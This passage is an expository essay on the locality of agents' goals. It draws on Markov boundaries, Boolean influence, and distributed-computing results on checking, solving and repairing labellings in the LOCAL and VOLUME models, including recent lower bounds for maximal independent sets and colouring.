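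Statisticians face the same problem when they look for the variables that predict an outcome. A Markov boundary is a set of variables that makes all others uninformative about the outcome, and that loses this property if anything is removed. According to *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, a set of molecular measurements is a Markov boundary of a trait exactly when it predicts the trait as well as possible and contains nothing redundant, and a trait can have several such sets. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* calls two sets information equivalent if each makes the other redundant for predicting the outcome. In its example, Y is a fixed multiple of X and the outcome is X + Y, so either variable alone determines the outcome.

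The sets can also have different sizes. Suppose a display always shows whether all three houses are warm. The display alone is enough to evaluate the goal about the houses, and so are the three houses without the display, and neither set contains an unnecessary part. Certificates can also shrink when fewer states are permitted. Kayal and colleagues' definition covers functions that have a value in only some states, so a certificate has to rule out only the permitted states where the answer is different.

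The intersection property guarantees a unique Markov boundary. It holds whenever every combination of values has positive probability, which is the statistical counterpart of letting variables vary freely. Allowing interventions also restores a unique support for objectives. If someone can change Y without changing X, the model must include states where X and Y differ, so the support of "X is 1" is just X.

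### Summaries instead of nodes

All of these counts treat a variable as either used or unused. The comment that compared locality with abstraction, apparently by John Wentworth, suggests something less strict. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) introduced him as an independent alignment researcher working on formalising abstraction.

Let X be some variables near the agent. A Markov blanket around X is a set of surrounding variables that carries all the information X provides about the rest of the world. According to the comment, anything outside the blanket depends on X only through a summary, f(X). An agent whose goal concerns only things outside the blanket then has a reason to control f(X), but no reason to control any other detail of X.

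One can make this exact by letting f(x) be the list of probabilities that X = x gives to every possible state of the outside. If Z stands for the outside variables and U depends only on them, then

E[U(Z) | X = x] = Σ_z U(z)·P(z | x).

The right-hand side depends on x only through the probabilities P(z | x), which are exactly what f(x) records. If the agent sets X, these are the probabilities that result from setting it. The same summary works for every objective about the outside. The commenter thought this sounded like instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones.

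A room of 40 cubic metres contains about 10^27 molecules of air, but its effect on a distant thermostat depends on little more than the room's temperature. In the small world, the three houses can affect the vase only through the grid. If the grid responds only to their total load, switching off a heater in one house has the same effect on the vase as switching off an equally powerful heater in another.

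None of these nearby variables is in the support of the vase goal. The comment is about the route an agent can take to affect a distant goal, and the commenter acknowledged that this isn't quite Shimi's notion. Shimi still saw a close resemblance to volume and proposed replacing "the node is not used" with "only f(X) is used", but didn't say how to count such summaries.

Suppose a goal depends on the total load of the three houses, and each house draws a whole number of kilowatts from 0 to 7. The support has three variables, and recording all their values takes nine bits. The total has only 22 possible values, so it carries less than 4.5 bits of information. If only the total affects the grid, one might reasonably count the total as one item.

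However, the summaries must not be tailored to each goal. Any yes-or-no objective is itself a one-bit summary of the world, so "every vase in the galaxy is whole" would otherwise also count as one item. The f(X) in the comment avoids this because it depends on how the world works and is the same for all distant goals. Each vase could affect different things around it, so each would keep its own summary and the count would stay large.

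### How much each variable matters

In practice, a summary is rarely exact. The position of one molecule has some effect outside the room, however slight, and Shimi acknowledged this "exactness issue" in the same reply. The theory of Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, has a standard way of grading such effects. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, define the influence of variable i as the fraction of states in which changing i alone changes the answer:

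Inf_i(U) = Pr[U(x) ≠ U(x with variable i flipped)],

where every state x is equally likely. A variable is in the support exactly when its influence is above zero.

A majority vote of 101 variables has 101 times the support of an objective that reads only one of them, but only about 8 times the total influence. In the majority vote, a variable can change the result only when the other 100 are split evenly, which has a probability of about 0.08, so the 101 influences add up to about 8. In the other objective, one variable has an influence of 1 and the rest have 0, so the total is 1. These totals are the average number of variables that could each change the result on their own. The majority vote's other counts are much higher than 8. It takes 51 matching votes to certify a result, and an inspector may have to read all 101.

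Influence depends on how likely each state is. For the goal that all three houses are warm, a house affects whether the goal is met only when the other two are warm, so its influence is 1/4 if all states are equally likely and 0.98 if each house is independently warm 99% of the time. The goal that at least one of 101 lamps is lit has the same support as the majority vote, but each lamp's influence is only 2^−100 if all states are equally likely, because some other lamp is almost always lit.

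*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) defines influence for objectives with numerical values as the average squared change in value. Under this definition, the room has an influence of 1 and the vase an influence of one millionth in the earlier objective R + 0.001·V.

Influence can also be defined for a whole region. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) reviews four definitions, including Ben-Or and Linial's, which is the probability that the answer is still undecided after all the variables outside the region are set at random. If the region is everything beyond distance r from the agent, this is the probability that a ball of radius r is not enough to determine the answer. For the room that is at home 99% of the time, the influence of everything more than two edges away is 1%, if the calculation uses those odds. In the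 majority vote, the result is still undecided about three-quarters of the time after 90 of the 101 variables are set.

The adaptive count also limits how thinly an objective can spread its dependence. Blanc and colleagues cite an inequality by O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio, which guarantees that some variable has an influence of at least

4μ(1 − μ)/D,

where μ is the fraction of states in which the answer is yes and D is the adaptive count. The switch and lamps have μ = 1/2 and D = 2, so at least one of them must have an influence of 1/2 or more, and in fact all three have exactly 1/2. Conversely, if an objective is true in half of all states and no variable has an influence above 1%, evaluating it takes at least 100 readings in the worst case.

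Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proves a similar result for numerical objectives. It covers functions with values between 0 and 1 that are sums of terms, each multiplying together at most d variables. If such a function has a variance of at least ε over random states, some variable has an influence of at least (ε/d)^7. Turturean found the proof with an AI research system.

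The bound does not depend on the number of variables, so it applies even to an objective whose support covers a galaxy. It is weak when the variance is small. For example, the fraction of a million vases that are whole is a sum of terms with one variable each, so d = 1, but each vase has an influence of only 10^−12. This is consistent with the theorem because the fraction is close to one half in nearly every random state, so its variance is 2.5 × 10^−7.

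## Checking, solving and repairing reach different distances

A goal's radius is about checking an arrangement that already exists. In the comments under *Locality of goals*, Shimi likened it to the standard measure in distributed computing, which is how far a machine must look to work out its own answer, but that measure is about producing part of a new arrangement. Many problems on networks are easy to check by comparing neighbours, yet to solve them each machine must look further as the network grows. Repairing a damaged solution can mean changing things even further away.

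### The LOCAL model

The standard measure comes from the LOCAL model, in which every node of a graph is a computer and every edge is a communication link. All nodes run the same program. Each node starts with a unique identifier and the value of n, the number of nodes, but no map of the graph. In each round, every node exchanges messages of any length with its neighbours and does any amount of calculation. At the end, each node outputs its own part of the answer, such as its colour. The measure is the number of rounds. In a randomized algorithm, each node also has a private supply of random bits, and the algorithm may fail with a small probability, typically at most 1/n.

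Running for T rounds is equivalent to giving every node a view of the ball of radius T around it. Rozhoň shows this in both directions. If every node passes on everything it has received, then after T rounds it has the contents of the ball of radius T. Conversely, someone who can see the ball of radius T around a node can work out the state of every node within distance T − 1 after the first round. From those states they can work out the state of every node within distance T − 2 after the second round, and so on until they reach the central node's final answer after round T.

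### Locally checkable problems

A locally checkable problem consists of a finite set of labels, a constant radius r and a list of permitted labelled balls of radius r. A labelling is a valid solution exactly when the ball around every node is on the list. Colouring a graph so that neighbours differ is locally checkable with r = 1, because checking a node only requires comparing its colour with its neighbours' colours.

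The checking radius also differs from Shimi's radius, because it measures how large each condition is rather than how far the furthest condition is from the agent. Suppose the objective for a ring of 1,000 nodes is that every two neighbours have different colours. An agent at one node would have to see all 1,000 colours to evaluate this objective, so Shimi's radius is 500. The checking radius is only 1, because each node compares its colour with its neighbours' colours and the objective holds if no node finds a match.

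Neither number changes with the number of colours available. The distance needed to find a colouring changes a great deal.

### Colouring

Two-colouring a ring of n nodes (n even) takes at least about n/4 rounds. The colours must alternate, so whether two nodes on opposite sides get the same colour depends on whether the distance between them is even or odd. In fewer than n/4 rounds, no third node can get a message to both of them, so they can't determine which it is.

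A third colour removes most of this difficulty. In a simple method Rozhoň describes, every node flips a coin and becomes red if it gets heads and neither neighbour does. The nodes after each red node then alternate between the other two colours until the next red node. The number of rounds depends on the longest stretch without a red node. In any three consecutive nodes, there is a 1/8 chance that only the middle one gets heads, which makes it red. A given stretch of ℓ nodes therefore has no red node with probability at most (7/8)^⌊ℓ/3⌋. In a ring of a million nodes, the chance that any stretch of 621 nodes lacks a red one is less than one in a million. Two-colouring the same ring takes at least about 250,000 rounds.

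This method takes O(log n) rounds, while the best methods take O(log* n). Fuchs and Kuhn (2026), in *Distributed (Δ+1)-Coloring in O(√Δ + log\* n) Rounds*, credit Linial with proving that no deterministic algorithm can do better and Naor with extending the proof to randomized ones. Their algorithm colours any graph with Δ + 1 colours in O(√Δ + log* n) rounds. Each node has at most Δ neighbours, so at least one colour is always free.

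Taking away one colour makes the problem harder. Rosenbaum and Suomela report that, for a fixed Δ of at least 3, colouring with Δ colours takes at least order log log n rounds with randomness and order log n without. The best known algorithms take somewhat longer, about (log log n)^(5/3) rounds with randomness and (log n)^(5/3) without, ignoring smaller factors, according to *Distributed Colouring with 4/3 chi Colours for Hyperbolic Random Graphs* (2026).

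With fewer colours still, the number of rounds needed eventually jumps. *Sublogarithmic Distributed Vertex Coloring with Optimal Number of Colors* (Flin, Halldórsson and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that colours a graph with Δ − k colours, whenever such a colouring exists, in O((log log n)^4) rounds. It works for every k below a threshold t, the largest whole number with (t + 1)(t + 2) ≤ Δ. For k at or above t, earlier work shows that the problem takes order n/Δ rounds. If Δ is 110, then t is 9, so a colouring with 102 colours is quick to find, but one with 101 can require a view across much of the graph, even though checking either colouring takes a radius of 1.

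The number of rounds needed to solve a locally checkable problem also has a gap on graphs where Δ is bounded, by a theorem of Chang, Kopelowitz and Pettie that Fuchs and Kuhn cite. If a deterministic algorithm solves such a problem in fewer than order log n rounds, or a randomized algorithm solves it in fewer than order log log n rounds, then some algorithm solves it in O(log* n) rounds.

### Maximal independent sets

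An independent set is a set of nodes that contains no two neighbours, and it is maximal if no other node can join it. A maximal independent set is checkable at radius 1, because a node in the set must have no neighbour in the set and a node outside it must have at least one.

In 1986 Luby, and separately Alon, Babai and Itai, published randomized algorithms that find such a set in O(log n) rounds. In Luby's version, every remaining node repeatedly draws a random number. A node joins the set if its number is larger than all its neighbours' numbers, and it and its neighbours then drop out. Nobody has since found an algorithm with a better bound in terms of n that works on every graph.

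In *No Truly Sublogarithmic-Round Algorithm for Distributed MIS in the LOCAL Model*, Khoury and Schild (2026) proved that any randomized algorithm that succeeds with constant probability on every graph needs at least order log n / log log n rounds, which leaves little room for faster algorithms. The best earlier lower bound was order √log n.

Most earlier lower bounds used graphs that look like trees around every node. Those graphs could not give a much stronger result here, because a known algorithm takes only O(√log n) rounds on graphs without short cycles. Khoury and Schild therefore begin with a treelike skeleton in which every node has D neighbours, with D of order log n. They replace each skeleton node with a clique, a group of n^c nodes that are all joined to one another, for some constant c between 0 and 1. Where an edge joined two skeleton nodes, they link each node in one clique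 to each node in the other with probability 1/2.

An independent set can contain at most one node from each clique, and a maximal one almost certainly contains exactly one. It could miss a clique only if every node in that clique were linked to a chosen node in one of the D neighbouring cliques. Each node has a chance of about 2^−D of having no such link, and the clique has far more than 2^D nodes, so at least one node is almost certainly unlinked and could be added to the set.

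In one round of Luby's algorithm on this graph, about one clique in D gains a chosen node and drops out. A typical remaining clique loses about one of its D neighbouring cliques and a constant fraction of its own nodes. The result looks like the original graph with slightly smaller cliques and D reduced by about 1, so the algorithm needs on the order of D rounds.

To rule out every other algorithm, Khoury and Schild track two probabilities. Occupancy, p, is the chance that a given clique contains a chosen node. Conflict is the chance that two neighbouring cliques both contain a chosen node and that the two nodes are linked. They prove that any rule with a view of radius r and no conflicts satisfies

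p ≤ 5000·r·log D / D.

A correct algorithm needs p close to 1, so r must be at least of order D / log D, which is the same order as log n / log log n.

The proof uses round elimination, which turns an algorithm that takes r rounds into one that takes r − 1, and repeats until no rounds are left. Here, removing a round means hiding the outermost layer of links from each clique's view. For each smaller view, the new rule keeps only the nodes the old rule would choose most often, then picks among them at random, using their probabilities averaged over the hidden links. Dropping the rarer choices lowers occupancy, and picking at random can create conflicts because neighbouring cliques no longer base their choices on the same hidden links.

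Both losses are small. A clique's choice carries a limited amount of information, and its links to its D neighbours are independent, so the links to any one neighbour account for at most about 1/D of that information. Hiding those links changes the chance of a conflict only slightly. With no rounds left, neighbouring cliques choose without any information about the links between them, and the conflict probability is exactly p²/2, so p must be low whenever the conflict probability is. Accounting for the losses one round at a time gives a weaker bound of about √D rounds. To get the full bound, Khoury and Schild first drop all the rarer choices, then average over the hidden layers in one step.

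Khoury and Schild had found the hard graph by December 2024 and shown that no two-round algorithm works on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 came up with the idea of tracking occupancy and conflict, proved the final bound and wrote a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

The theorem is about growth and gives no useful number for a real network. Even for r = 1, the bound on p drops below 1 only when D exceeds about 54,000. The construction sets D to a quarter of the natural logarithm of n, so n would need more than 90,000 digits. Khoury and Schild chose their constants loosely, and a more careful proof could lower this figure.

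The new bound does not cover maximal matching, in which nodes pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain. The best lower bound for that problem is order √log n, from *Round Elimination via Self-Reduction* (Khoury and Schild, 2025). *New Hardness Results for the LOCAL Model via a Simple Self-Reduction* (Balliu, Casagrande and colleagues, 2025) shortened the proof and extended it to edge colouring. *Distributed Lower Bounds via Automatic Self-Reduction* (Balliu, d'Amore and Olivetti, 2026) showed that the method is a special case of ordinary round elimination.

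### Repairing a partial solution

A partial solution leaves some nodes unlabelled, and filling one of these holes sometimes requires changing other labels too. *Local Mending* (Balliu, Hirvonen and colleagues, 2021) defines a problem's mending radius as the distance from a hole within which changes are always enough to fill it. *Mending Partial Solutions with Few Changes* (Melnyk, Suomela and Villani, 2022) defines a problem's mending volume as the number of labels that must change, including the new one. Both measures assume the best possible repair of the worst partial solution on n nodes. A repair may change existing labels but not erase them, and it may leave other holes unfilled.

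For example, a path of 101 nodes, numbered 0 to 100, uses two colours, A and B. Nodes 0 to 49 alternate, starting with A, so node 49 is B. Node 50 is empty. Nodes 51 to 100 also alternate, starting with A. Neither colour fits node 50, because one neighbour is B and the other is A. The only solution is to swap every colour on one side, since a node that kept its old colour would clash with a neighbour that changed. The repair therefore changes 51 labels, including the new one at node 50, and reaches nodes up to 50 edges away. A third colour would fill node 50 without any other changes.

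In this example, two-colouring is hard both to solve and to repair. Balliu and colleagues also construct a problem that is easy to solve but hard to repair. Each node on a path is labelled A, B, 1, 2 or 3. The path must use only letters or only numbers, and neighbours must have different labels. Starting from an unlabelled path, all the nodes can be given numbers in order log* n rounds. But repairing the half-finished path of letters above requires relabelling every node to switch to numbers, or half of them to keep the letters.

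| Problem on a path of n nodes | Distance to check | Distance to solve | Distance to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours | 1 | Θ(n) | Θ(n) |
| Three colours | 1 | Θ(log* n) | O(1) |
| Two letters or three numbers, never mixed | 1 | Θ(log* n) | Θ(n) |

Balliu and colleagues proved that if a locally checkable problem has a constant mending radius T, nodes can solve it in O(log* n) rounds. The algorithm starts with every node empty and fills many holes at the same time. Repairs at holes at least 2T + 1 apart never change the same node, and a quick colouring can sort the nodes into groups whose members are at least that far apart. This gives a short algorithm for colouring a grid with four colours, where changes within distance 2 are always enough to fill a hole, but no constant distance is enough with three colours.

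On paths and cycles, the mending radius and mending volume of a locally checkable problem are each always either O(1) or Θ(n). On trees, the radius can also be Θ(log n), but nothing else. Melnyk and colleagues found problems on trees with volumes of Θ((log n)^k) for infinitely many values of k ≥ 1, and of Θ(n^α) for infinitely many values of α between 0 and 1. No problem on trees has a volume that grows at a rate between constant and log n. On rooted trees, none has a volume between the powers of log n and the powers of n either, but the question is still open for trees in general.

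Three of their problems show that repairs with the same radius can have very different volumes. In each problem, the graph is a balanced tree where every node above the leaves has three children. The root must be red, and every red node above the leaves must have at least i red children, where i is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the problem. If the root is empty and every other node is white, the repair has to run from the root down to the leaves in all three problems. A tree with ten levels below the root has 88,573 nodes, and the repair changes 11 of them when i is 1; 2,047 when i is 2; and all of them when i is 3.

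Repair can also be moderately hard. *Faster Distributed Δ-Coloring via a Reduction to MIS* (2025) credits Panconesi and Srinivasan with showing that, when a colouring with Δ colours has one uncoloured node, it can be completed by recolouring a path of O(log n / log Δ) nodes. Mending volume counts changes to an existing state, so it is closer to the size of an affected set than to Shimi's radius.

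### Objectives made of local conditions

Many objectives are sums of small conditions,

U(x) = Σ_v u_v(x),

where each term u_v reads only the variables near node v. On a ring, u_v could be 1 if node v has a different colour from both neighbours and 0 otherwise. Each term reads three variables. With two colours, getting the highest possible total still requires nodes on opposite sides of the ring to coordinate. Showing that every term of an objective is local therefore does not show that pursuing the objective takes only local information.

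The need for coordination depends on how close to perfect the result has to be. Nodes with a view of radius r can divide the ring into stretches of length order r and alternate colours within each. Faults then occur only where stretches meet, at roughly one node in r. This nearly perfect colouring scores almost as high as a perfect one under a sum, but scores zero under a yes-or-no objective that requires every condition to hold.

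Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Infinite Worlds from One Example*, proved a similar trade-off for programs that generate maps for video games. Every small window of the map must match a window somewhere in an example picture. If the picture shows a brick wall, no permitted window lets a line of mortar end or step up, so the position of each row relative to the mortar must stay the same along its whole length. Suppose each cell is a fixed function of independent random numbers within distance r. Cells far apart then choose their positions independently, and wherever they disagree, there must be a forbidden window between them. If the windows are 3 × 3 and the position is equally likely to take either of two values, the share of forbidden windows is at least

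0.5/(2r + 4),

which is about 2.1% for r = 10 and 0.25% for r = 100.

They also trained a neural cellular automaton (a small network that repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours) and a diffusion model on 12 example pictures with this property. They counted a map as valid if no more than one window in a thousand was forbidden after an attempt at local repair. With only independent random numbers, neither model succeeded on any of the 12 pictures. When the models also received the missing information, such as each row's position, the automaton succeeded on 10 and the diffusion model on 8, so a shared signal can substitute for seeing more of the picture.

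An objective can also be easier to achieve than to check. For example, the heating controller may be able to keep the distant vase intact by leaving everything off, without observing anything.

### From networks to a single agent

The LOCAL model describes many nodes that must all decide at once, whereas Shimi's post is about one system. An agent that labels nodes one at a time can build a maximal independent set by looking only at each node's neighbours and adding the node if none of them is already in the set. Rozhoň calls this a sequential local algorithm and explains that, for any locally checkable problem, the sequential and simultaneous distances differ by at most a power of log n. The nodes in Khoury and Schild's theorem therefore need to see far because they decide simultaneously.

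Rozhoň's sequential algorithms must work whatever order the nodes come in. An agent that chooses its own route has an even easier task. It can two-colour an even ring by walking around it and giving each node the opposite colour from the last, although it must still visit all n nodes. The LOCAL bounds are more relevant to a system that acts through many copies at once that have little time to communicate.

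The nodes in the LOCAL model also don't know the layout of their graph, while Shimi's definition takes a model of the world as given. If the nodes of an even ring knew their positions, those at even positions could choose one colour and those at odd positions the other, without communicating. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi note that using position gets around their bound too, but a generator that relies on position alone produces the same world every time. The LOCAL bounds come largely from uncertainty about the graph itself, whereas an agent that knows its world graph lacks only the values of the variables.

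The bounds are for the worst graphs, and small changes can make those graphs easier. In *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS*, Dey, Dufoulon and colleagues (2026) showed that adding a number of random edges proportional to n log n to any graph of n nodes lets the nodes find a maximal independent set in O(√log n) rounds. But with fewer than about (n ln n)/4 random edges, or 3.5 million for a million nodes, some graphs remain as hard as before.

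Some kinds of graph are much easier. Dey and colleagues cite an algorithm that takes O(log* n) rounds on unit-disk graphs, which join points on a plane that lie within a fixed distance of each other. On hyperbolic random graphs, another common model of networks, *Distributed Symmetry Breaking on Hyperbolic Random Graphs* (2026) proves that the number of rounds still grows at least as fast as log log n / log log log n.

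The number of rounds needed also depends on how many neighbours each node has. In Khoury and Schild's hard graph, each node has at least about n^c neighbours. If every node has at most some fixed number of neighbours, finding a maximal independent set takes only O(log* n) rounds. The small heating world is an example of this easier case, since none of its variables has more than five neighbours. The 2026 bound would matter for a world in which single variables directly affect enormous numbers of others.

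## How much must be read, with and without randomness

The LOCAL model measures only how far an algorithm looks, while the VOLUME model counts the nodes it visits, so its choice of route matters. For some problems, using randomness reduces the number of visits from a million to a few hundred. The reduction is much smaller when a question has only one right answer, as a yes-or-no objective does.

### The VOLUME model

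Rosenbaum and Suomela define the model for graphs in which no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours. The algorithm starts at one node and keeps a set of visited nodes. In each query, it picks a visited node and one of that node's numbered edges. It receives the identifier, number of neighbours and whole input of the node at the other end, which joins the visited set. The algorithm can use all earlier replies to choose its next query, and it stops when it can output the starting node's label. Its volume is the largest number of nodes it visits in any execution on any graph with n nodes.

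Each of the n nodes runs its own execution without seeing what the others output, but the outputs must together form a valid solution. As in the LOCAL model, a randomized algorithm gives each node private random bits and may fail with a small probability, here O(1/n). The bits are part of the node's input, so any execution that visits the node can read them.

An older model, local computation algorithms, lets an execution jump to any node and gives all executions one shared random string. *On the Locality of the Lovász Local Lemma* (Davies-Peck, 2025) says that these differences often have little effect. *Non-Local Probes Do Not Help with Graph Problems* (Göös, Hirvonen and colleagues, 2015) proved that jumps do not help deterministic algorithms that make few queries, for a large class of problems that includes the locally checkable ones. The proof runs the algorithm as if the input graph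 were a small part of an enormous invented graph with shuffled identifiers. A jump then almost always lands in the invented part, which is already available to every node.

Consensus is an exception. All nodes must output the same bit, and at least one node must have that bit as its input. With jumps, every node can read node 1 and copy its bit. Without jumps, some nodes must look across much of the network. The vase goal is an exception for the same reason.

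### LeafColoring

Take a tree in which every node has either two children or none, and give every node an input colour, red or blue. In the problem Rosenbaum and Suomela call LeafColoring, a leaf must output its input colour, and every other node must output the same colour as one of its children outputs. (For general graphs, the input also names each node's parent and children. Nodes whose labels do not fit together output their own colour, and the rest form something close to a collection of trees.)

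A radius of about log₂ n is enough to solve the problem. Every node has a leaf within that distance below it, since otherwise the levels below would hold more than n nodes. Each node can output the colour of its nearest leaf, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie. The next node on the way to that leaf has the same nearest leaf, so it outputs the same colour. But searching that far can mean visiting most of the tree.

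With random bits, each node can flip a coin to pick one of its children. To find its output, a node follows these picks down to a leaf and copies the leaf's colour. All walks that pass through a node continue the same way from there, so every node outputs the same colour as the child it picked.

These walks are short in every tree. At each step, at least one child of the current node has a subtree with at most half as many nodes as the current node's subtree, and the walk moves to such a child with probability at least 1/2. The walk can make at most log₂ n such moves before it reaches a leaf. Rosenbaum and Suomela use this to show that a walk takes at least 16 log₂ n steps with probability at most 1/n³.

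In a tree of about 3,000,000 nodes, 16 log₂ n is about 344 steps. The chance that any of the three million walks is longer than that is at most about one in nine trillion. The average length from any starting node is at most 43 steps.

The walks agree only because every execution can read each node's coin. Otherwise, each execution would have to choose its own path, and a node and both its children could end up at leaves of different colours.

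### Defeating every deterministic algorithm

Without randomness, solving LeafColoring takes a number of visits proportional to n. Rosenbaum and Suomela prove this with an adversary, an imaginary opponent who builds the tree while the algorithm explores it. The algorithm starts at the root. Whenever it queries a child it has not seen, the adversary supplies a new red node with two unexplored children, so the algorithm never reaches a leaf.

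When the algorithm stops and outputs a colour for the root, the adversary puts a leaf at every unexplored position and gives all the leaves the opposite colour. In the only valid solution, every node outputs the leaves' colour, so the root's output is wrong. The completed tree has at most 2q + 3 nodes after q queries, so it stays within n nodes if the algorithm makes fewer than n/3 queries and n is not tiny. With 3,000,000 nodes, every deterministic algorithm therefore needs at least 1,000,000 queries on some tree, compared with about 344 steps for the random walk.

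The hard tree is different for each algorithm. On a complete binary tree, where all leaves are at the same depth, any downward path reaches a leaf in about log₂ n steps, so "always go left" works well. The same rule is slow on a tree whose left-hand path is 1,500,000 nodes long, with a single leaf hanging to the right of each node. A random walk on that tree takes two steps on average.

An adversary can predict each query a deterministic algorithm will make, so building the tree during the run has the same effect as preparing it in advance for that algorithm. For the random walk, the adversary must prepare the tree before seeing the coin flips. A fixed formula that turns each node's identifier into "left" or "right" would also do well if the identifiers were assigned at random, but the lower bound applies to trees built to defeat that formula.

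### Yao's principle

Randomness does not reduce the radius that LeafColoring needs. Rosenbaum and Suomela prove this on a complete binary tree of depth k. All nodes above the leaves are red, and one fair coin determines whether the leaves are all red or all blue. The root must output the leaves' colour. A deterministic algorithm that reads only nodes within k − 1 edges of the root reads no leaf, so its output is the same in both cases and is right half the time.

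Yao's principle extends this to randomized algorithms. Once all the random bits are fixed, a randomized algorithm becomes a deterministic one, so we can treat it as a random choice among deterministic algorithms. For any probability distribution over inputs,

(success on the worst input) ≤ (average success over the inputs) ≤ (average success of the best deterministic algorithm).

The first inequality holds because the worst case cannot be better than the average. The second holds because a mixture of deterministic algorithms cannot do better on average than the best one in the mixture. The best deterministic algorithm here succeeds half the time, so every randomized algorithm with the same radius fails at least half the time on one of the two colourings.

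Proving a lower bound this way requires only a distribution of inputs that is hard for deterministic algorithms. The adversary's argument does not provide such a distribution, because it uses a different tree for each algorithm.

### BalancedTree

BalancedTree also has a radius of Θ(log n), but its volume is Θ(n) even with random bits. Each node's input lists its parent, its children, and its neighbours to the left and right on the same level of the tree. A node is compatible if these links are locally consistent. For example, its two children must be listed as each other's neighbours, and a leaf's neighbours must also be leaves. If every node is compatible, all leaves are at the same depth.

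An incompatible node must output "unbalanced". A compatible leaf outputs "balanced". Any other compatible node outputs "balanced" if both its children do, and otherwise outputs "unbalanced" with a pointer to a child that output "unbalanced". The root's output therefore depends on whether any node in the tree is incompatible.

Every node can compute its output from the part of the graph within about log₂ n edges of it. If the tree below the node is complete, the whole tree lies within that distance. Otherwise, Rosenbaum and Suomela show that an incompatible node lies within that distance.

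The proof that randomness does not reduce the volume turns any algorithm for BalancedTree into a conversation between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of N bits, a₁ to a_N, and Bob has another, b₁ to b_N. They want to know whether both strings have a 1 in the same position, while exchanging as few bits as possible.

They imagine a complete binary tree with N pairs of sibling leaves, one pair for each position. The leaves in pair i are labelled as each other's neighbours unless a_i and b_i are both 1, in which case the labels are missing and their parent is incompatible. Everything else in the tree is correct, so the root must output "balanced" exactly when no position has a 1 in both strings.

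Alice and Bob then simulate the algorithm from the root. Both know the tree above the leaves, so they can answer queries there without communicating. When the algorithm visits a leaf in pair i, they tell each other a_i and b_i, which takes two bits. If the algorithm makes T queries, they learn the answer after exchanging at most 2T bits.

But Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger had proved that this task takes a number of bits proportional to N, even if both people can flip coins and know that the strings share at most one 1. T must therefore be proportional to N, which is about a quarter of the number of nodes.

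Any leaf gives the root an acceptable answer in LeafColoring, but in BalancedTree the root's answer changes if a single link is missing among hundreds of thousands of pairs. Nothing higher in the tree shows where the link is missing.

Nodes need far fewer queries if they can send messages as well as read. Rosenbaum and Suomela describe a version in which each faulty node alerts its ancestors up to log₂ n levels above. Each node then needs only O(log n) queries and messages. The alerts reduce how much a node must read to check an objective without changing what the objective depends on.

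### Which costs are possible

Rosenbaum and Suomela constructed five families of locally checkable problems. Here k and ℓ are whole numbers with k ≤ ℓ, and ~ means that the entry omits factors that are powers of log n.

| Problem | Distance, randomized | Distance, deterministic | Volume, randomized | Volume, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeafColoring | log n | log n | log n | n |
| BalancedTree | log n | log n | n | n |
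| Hierarchical-THC(k) | n^(1/k) | n^(1/k) | ~n^(1/k) | ~n |
| Hybrid-THC(k) | log n | log n | ~n^(1/k) | ~n |
| HH-THC(k, ℓ) | n^(1/ℓ) | n^(1/ℓ) | ~n^(1/k) | ~n |

Hierarchical-THC uses paths with other paths hanging from them. With k = 2 and a million nodes, a top path of about 1,000 nodes might have another path of about 1,000 nodes hanging from each node. Under the rules, some node must explore one whole path, which takes on the order of 1,000 visits. Hybrid-THC combines this structure with BalancedTree, and HH-THC assigns each node to either Hierarchical-THC or Hybrid-THC.

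Randomness reduces volume at most exponentially, so LeafColoring's gap between log n and n is as large as possible. By contrast, if a locally checkable problem has a deterministic distance proportional to n, its randomized distance is nearly as large.

Brandt, Grunau and Rozhoň (2021) showed in *The Randomized Local Computation Complexity of the Lovász Local Lemma* that no locally checkable problem has a randomized volume between log* n and √log n. Grunau, Rozhoň and Brandt (2022) showed in *The Landscape of Distributed Complexities on Trees and Beyond* that any locally checkable problem whose volume grows more slowly than log* n has constant volume.

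The local lemma in that title concerns a collection of bad events, each of which has probability at most p and shares random variables with at most d others. If e·p·d ≤ 1, where e is about 2.718, some choice of values for the variables avoids all the events. Brandt and colleagues asked how many nodes one must visit to find the values for one event's variables. When d is bounded and the condition on p is somewhat stricter, one must visit Θ(log n) nodes. With their lower bound, they also answered a question from Rosenbaum and Suomela about directing every edge of a graph so that no node has all its edges pointing inwards.

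In *New Complexity Classes in Locally Checkable Labeling for Local Computation Algorithms*, Peng (2026) showed that randomized volume can take many values not previously known. For every whole number k ≥ 1, some locally checkable problem has a randomized volume of Θ((log n)^k). For every fraction p/q above 0 and up to 1, some problem has a randomized volume of n^(p/q), ignoring powers of log n. Both results also hold when an algorithm can jump to any node.

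Peng gets the powers of log n by stacking copies of a problem based on LeafColoring. Each node has an input bit and points to one child, and following the pointers leads to a leaf. The node must output whether the number of 1s along its path is odd or even. This is locally checkable, because each node's answer follows from its own bit and its chosen child's answer. Peng then attaches a separate tree to each node and hides the node's bit, so that recovering the bit requires the answer at that tree's root. A path of 20 nodes now requires 20 further walks of about 20 nodes each, or about 400 visits. Repeating this construction gives higher powers.

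The lower bound must hold even for algorithms that choose their pointers after seeing some of the bits, which they could do to make the answer easy to predict. Peng therefore uses a distribution of inputs in which every path from the root gives the same answer. With two levels, both answers are still equally likely given what an algorithm has seen after visiting far fewer than (log n)² nodes, and Yao's principle extends the bound to randomized algorithms.

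Much less is known about deterministic volume. Brandt and colleagues proved that colouring a tree with any fixed number of colours has a deterministic volume of Θ(n), if its nodes can have enough neighbours. With three or more colours, a radius of Θ(log n) is enough. Peng still lists it as unknown whether any locally checkable problem has a deterministic volume between log* n and n.

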